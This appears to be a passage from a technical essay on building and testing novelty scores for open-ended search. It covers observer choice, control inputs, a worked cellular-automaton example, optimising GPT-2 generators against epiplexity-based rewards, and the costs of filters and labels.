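| Novelty with learnability | Fails | Fails | Depends on what the observer can still learn | A random walk |
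| Epiplexity | Low | Low | Depends on the observer's computing power | Fixed random patterns, seen repeatedly |

### Why someone has to choose an observer

Whether output is noise can depend on the observer. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 128-bit key into a million bits. Someone with the key can describe the output in little more than 128 bits, while someone with limited computing power and no key needs nearly a million. The output is the same in both cases, so a score based only on the output can't distinguish them.

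More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure measured. Finzi and colleagues trained models of increasing size on rule 54. Those that predicted the final row directly had to learn about gliders and their collisions, and their measured epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Above a certain level, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better. It had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. A designer who upgrades the observer during a search may therefore see the score fall even though the automaton hasn't changed.

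People differ as observers too. Soros and colleagues write that the meanings of novelty, value and surprise in creativity research vary with who judges, what they judge and the context. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition by Hughes and colleagues but notes that it is subjective because observers differ. Hughes and colleagues describe an oracle that knows the optimal strategy for Go and judges programs by their win rate against that strategy. No new version of a Go program is ever novel to this oracle, though human experts keep learning from each one.

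They reply that a claim about open-endedness becomes measurable once someone fixes the observer. They add that the observer's error measure must be chosen without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's outputs, make up interesting ones and declare the system open-ended. The designer of a novelty score should therefore decide on the observer's inputs, memory, training time and error measure before looking at what the search finds.

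### A test procedure

The studies of individual scores used different checks. Combined, they give a procedure for testing a new score:

1. Run the score on control inputs whose correct ranking is obvious.
2. Run the search without selection, as in a shadow run, and compare the results. With the same number of candidates, a score that does useful work should lead to output that people prefer to the output of the random run.
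3. Rank examples that people have labelled, and compare the ranking with the base rate.
4. Optimise the score as hard as the budget allows, and look at the winners.
5. Measure the winners with a second score that the search did not optimise.

Each control input exposes a different mistake:

| Control input | What a high score would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Blank | The score rewards predictability, or divides by a number close to zero |
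| Frozen noise | It rewards the amount of detail, or mere preservation |
| Flicker | It rewards change even when the same frames return |
| Fresh noise | It rewards unpredictability |
| An interesting run with its frames shuffled | It ignores the order of events |
| Part noise, part blank | It rewards a middling amount of disorder |

The share of noise in the last input should go from 0% to 100% in small steps, because a score that favors a middle value may peak at any share. The test should include both short and long runs, because an agent can earn a learning-progress reward once for discovering that noise is random, and only a long run shows whether the reward then stops.

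The base rate matters because even a useless score can pick out interesting rules by chance. In a set of 500 labelled cellular automaton rules, 46 were interesting. Ten rules chosen at random would include at least one interesting rule 62% of the time, so showing one from a score's top ten is no evidence that the score works. Four interesting rules in the top ten would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The designer should set aside some of the labels for a final test, because trying many scores on the same labels will eventually produce one that fits them by luck.

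### A worked example

The first version of the score is the number of cells that change per step on a 64 by 64 grid with joined edges. It is easy to compute and clearly bad. Each control input below runs for 200 frames. From the second version on, a predictor trains on the first 100 frames and the score uses only the last 100.

The second version adds a learnability condition. The predictor is a table that records, for each of the 512 possible states of a cell and its eight neighbours, whether the cell usually changes at the next step. The score is the number of changes the table predicts correctly minus the number of predicted changes that don't happen. On fresh noise, the score averages zero.

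In the third version, the table now has to predict 16 steps ahead, using the 13 by 13 square around each cell, and it predicts no change for squares it hasn't seen before. A frame also counts only if no identical frame came earlier in the run.

| Input | Version 1: changes per step | Version 2: predictable changes | Version 3: predictable 16 steps ahead, in new frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
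| Frozen noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flicker | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Fresh noise | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |
| Half noise, half blank | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Chaos under Seeds | about 1,900 | about 1,900 | 0 |
| Glider, frames shuffled | 9.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Glider | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Sliding noise | 512 | 0 | 512 |

(The figure for Seeds is a rough estimate that treats neighbouring cells as independent.)

In version 1, the glider scores lower than its own shuffled frames, because a glider that jumps around changes more cells than one that moves smoothly. The learnability condition in version 2 removes random noise, but flicker still passes because it is perfectly predictable. Chaos also passes, because the next state of a cell in a Life-like automaton depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so the table learns the rule. The shuffled glider still scores higher than the real one, because the table correctly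 predicts that nearly every live cell will be dead in the next frame.

Version 3 deals with all of these. Flicker repeats its frames, chaos never puts the same large square in the table twice, and the real glider now ranks above the shuffled one. The glider also ranks above the standard control inputs and the chaotic rule.

Sliding noise, an extra control that copies the behaviour of the shifting rule 170, is a full grid of coin tosses that moves one cell sideways every fourth step. Version 2 scored it zero because most cells stay the same at most steps, so the table predicted no change. Version 3 looks far enough ahead to predict the movement, and sliding noise now scores about 50 times as high as the glider. The repair that removed chaos gave a high score to an input that version 2 had excluded, so a designer should rerun every control after every repair.

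Lining up successive frames before counting changes would stop movement alone from raising the score. Sliding noise would then score zero, but so would the glider. A better fix is the condition that Cisneros and colleagues added to joint compression, which requires the compressed length to change between the start and the end of a run. Sliding noise fails this condition, as does a glider drawn on the starting grid, but a run in which gliders emerge from disorder can pass.

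This fourth version would still not be ready for a real search. When many gliders and other patterns collide, the same 13 by 13 square rarely appears twice, so the table would treat these collisions much like chaos. The designer would need a predictor that generalises, such as a neural network, and would then have to rerun all the controls.

### Optimising hard against the score

Control inputs contain only the failures that someone has thought of, and optimisation can find others. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, carried out a test of this kind on language models. One copy of GPT-2, the generator, wrote text, and another copy, the learner, trained on it. They trained the generator with three different rewards:

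- how predictable the text is
- a learning-based reward computed only on the current batch of text
- an estimate of the gain in epiplexity, which is the fall in the learner's loss on all the text generated so far.

They then evaluated the text with measures that the rewards did not use directly. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so the learner's perplexity on real text shows how much training on generated text damaged the learner. This perplexity was 24.7 before training.

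| Reward for the generator | Perplexity of its text under the original GPT-2 | Repeated four-token sequences | Learner's perplexity on real text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 |
| Current batch only | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 |
| Epiplexity estimate | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 |
| None (generator left unchanged) | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 |
| Real text, for comparison | 25.4 | 3.4% | not applicable |

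The reward for predictability produced repetitive text, the language-model version of a frozen screen. The reward based on the current batch produced text close to noise, the version of a noisy screen. The epiplexity estimate led to neither, which is encouraging because the generator would have been rewarded for exploiting any weakness in it.

But the epiplexity-trained generator's text was very similar to the unchanged generator's. The reward may be hard to exploit, or the optimisation may have been too weak to exploit it. The learner given the epiplexity-trained generator's text also predicted real text slightly less well than the learner given the unchanged generator's text. On a set of language tasks, the four learners' average scores ranged only from 75.9 to 76.7, and Su and colleagues call these differences small compared with the variation between runs.

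Testing gives a clearer result when the search samples candidates at random. If none of N independent random candidates is a high-scoring degenerate solution, then with 95% confidence such solutions make up less than 3/N of all candidates. After a test of 1,000 candidates that finds none, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so a search of ten million could still produce 30,000 of them. This limit doesn't apply when training changes the candidates step by step, because training can reach outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. The best a designer can do then is test with at least as much optimisation as the real search will use and keep inspecting the top-scoring candidates during the search.

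The second score is useful only while nothing optimises it. If a designer adds a repetition penalty to the reward, low repetition no longer shows that the text is good, and the designer needs a new check.

### What filters and labels cost

Every filter throws away some real novelty. Suppose again that 9,900 of 10,000 rules are disordered and the other 100 are interesting. A filter that wrongly passes 5% of the disordered rules and correctly passes 80% of the interesting ones leaves 495 disordered rules and 80 interesting ones. A second, independent filter with the same error rates leaves about 25 and 64. Most of the remaining rules are now interesting, but 36 of the original 100 interesting rules are gone. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the second one would remove less noise than this.

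Filters lose some kinds of rules more than others. Requiring the observer to learn quickly discards structure that takes longer to learn, and requiring variants to persist for a long time discards useful ones that better ones soon replace. A filter may therefore reject the most unusual output. A designer can estimate the loss by having people look at a random sample of rejected candidates.

Human labels are expensive, reflect the taste of a few people, and come from output that already exists. People who have seen only gliders and blinking patterns can judge a new rule by whether it produces something similar, but a search is supposed to find things nobody has labelled. When a task has an exact check, rewarding only correct answers avoids part of this problem, although it doesn't stop padding.

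### Can any fixed measure suffice?

Some researchers think that quantifying open-endedness is a mistake. Hughes and colleagues, who disagree, cite Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023) as holding this view. One argument for it is that any measure rests on a model of what can change, and an open-ended system should eventually do something the model doesn't cover. MODES, for example, measures complexity by the number of informative sites in a genome. If the organisms began to teach each other skills, their behaviour could become far more complex while this number stayed the same.

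Hughes and colleagues reply that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important. Their definition fixes only how to judge predictions, not which features may change, and the observer's model can keep learning as the system does new things. An observer who watches the organisms' behaviour could notice teaching, even if nobody had thought of it when the simulation began. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if the standard for being reasonable is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation.

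The reply works better in theory than in practice, because Solomonoff induction is not computable and real observers have limits. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until their memory is full and they forget old articles as they read new ones. After that, a longer history may no longer help. An observer that receives only genomes would also miss the teaching, no matter how well it learned.

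In a practical search, the measure only has to work for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, where novelty starts to level off after about a month. A designer can use one score for a run of that length, then inspect the results and replace the score if it has started to favour trivial output. Values from the old and new scores aren't comparable, so the designer should keep a frozen copy of the old score and apply it to both periods.
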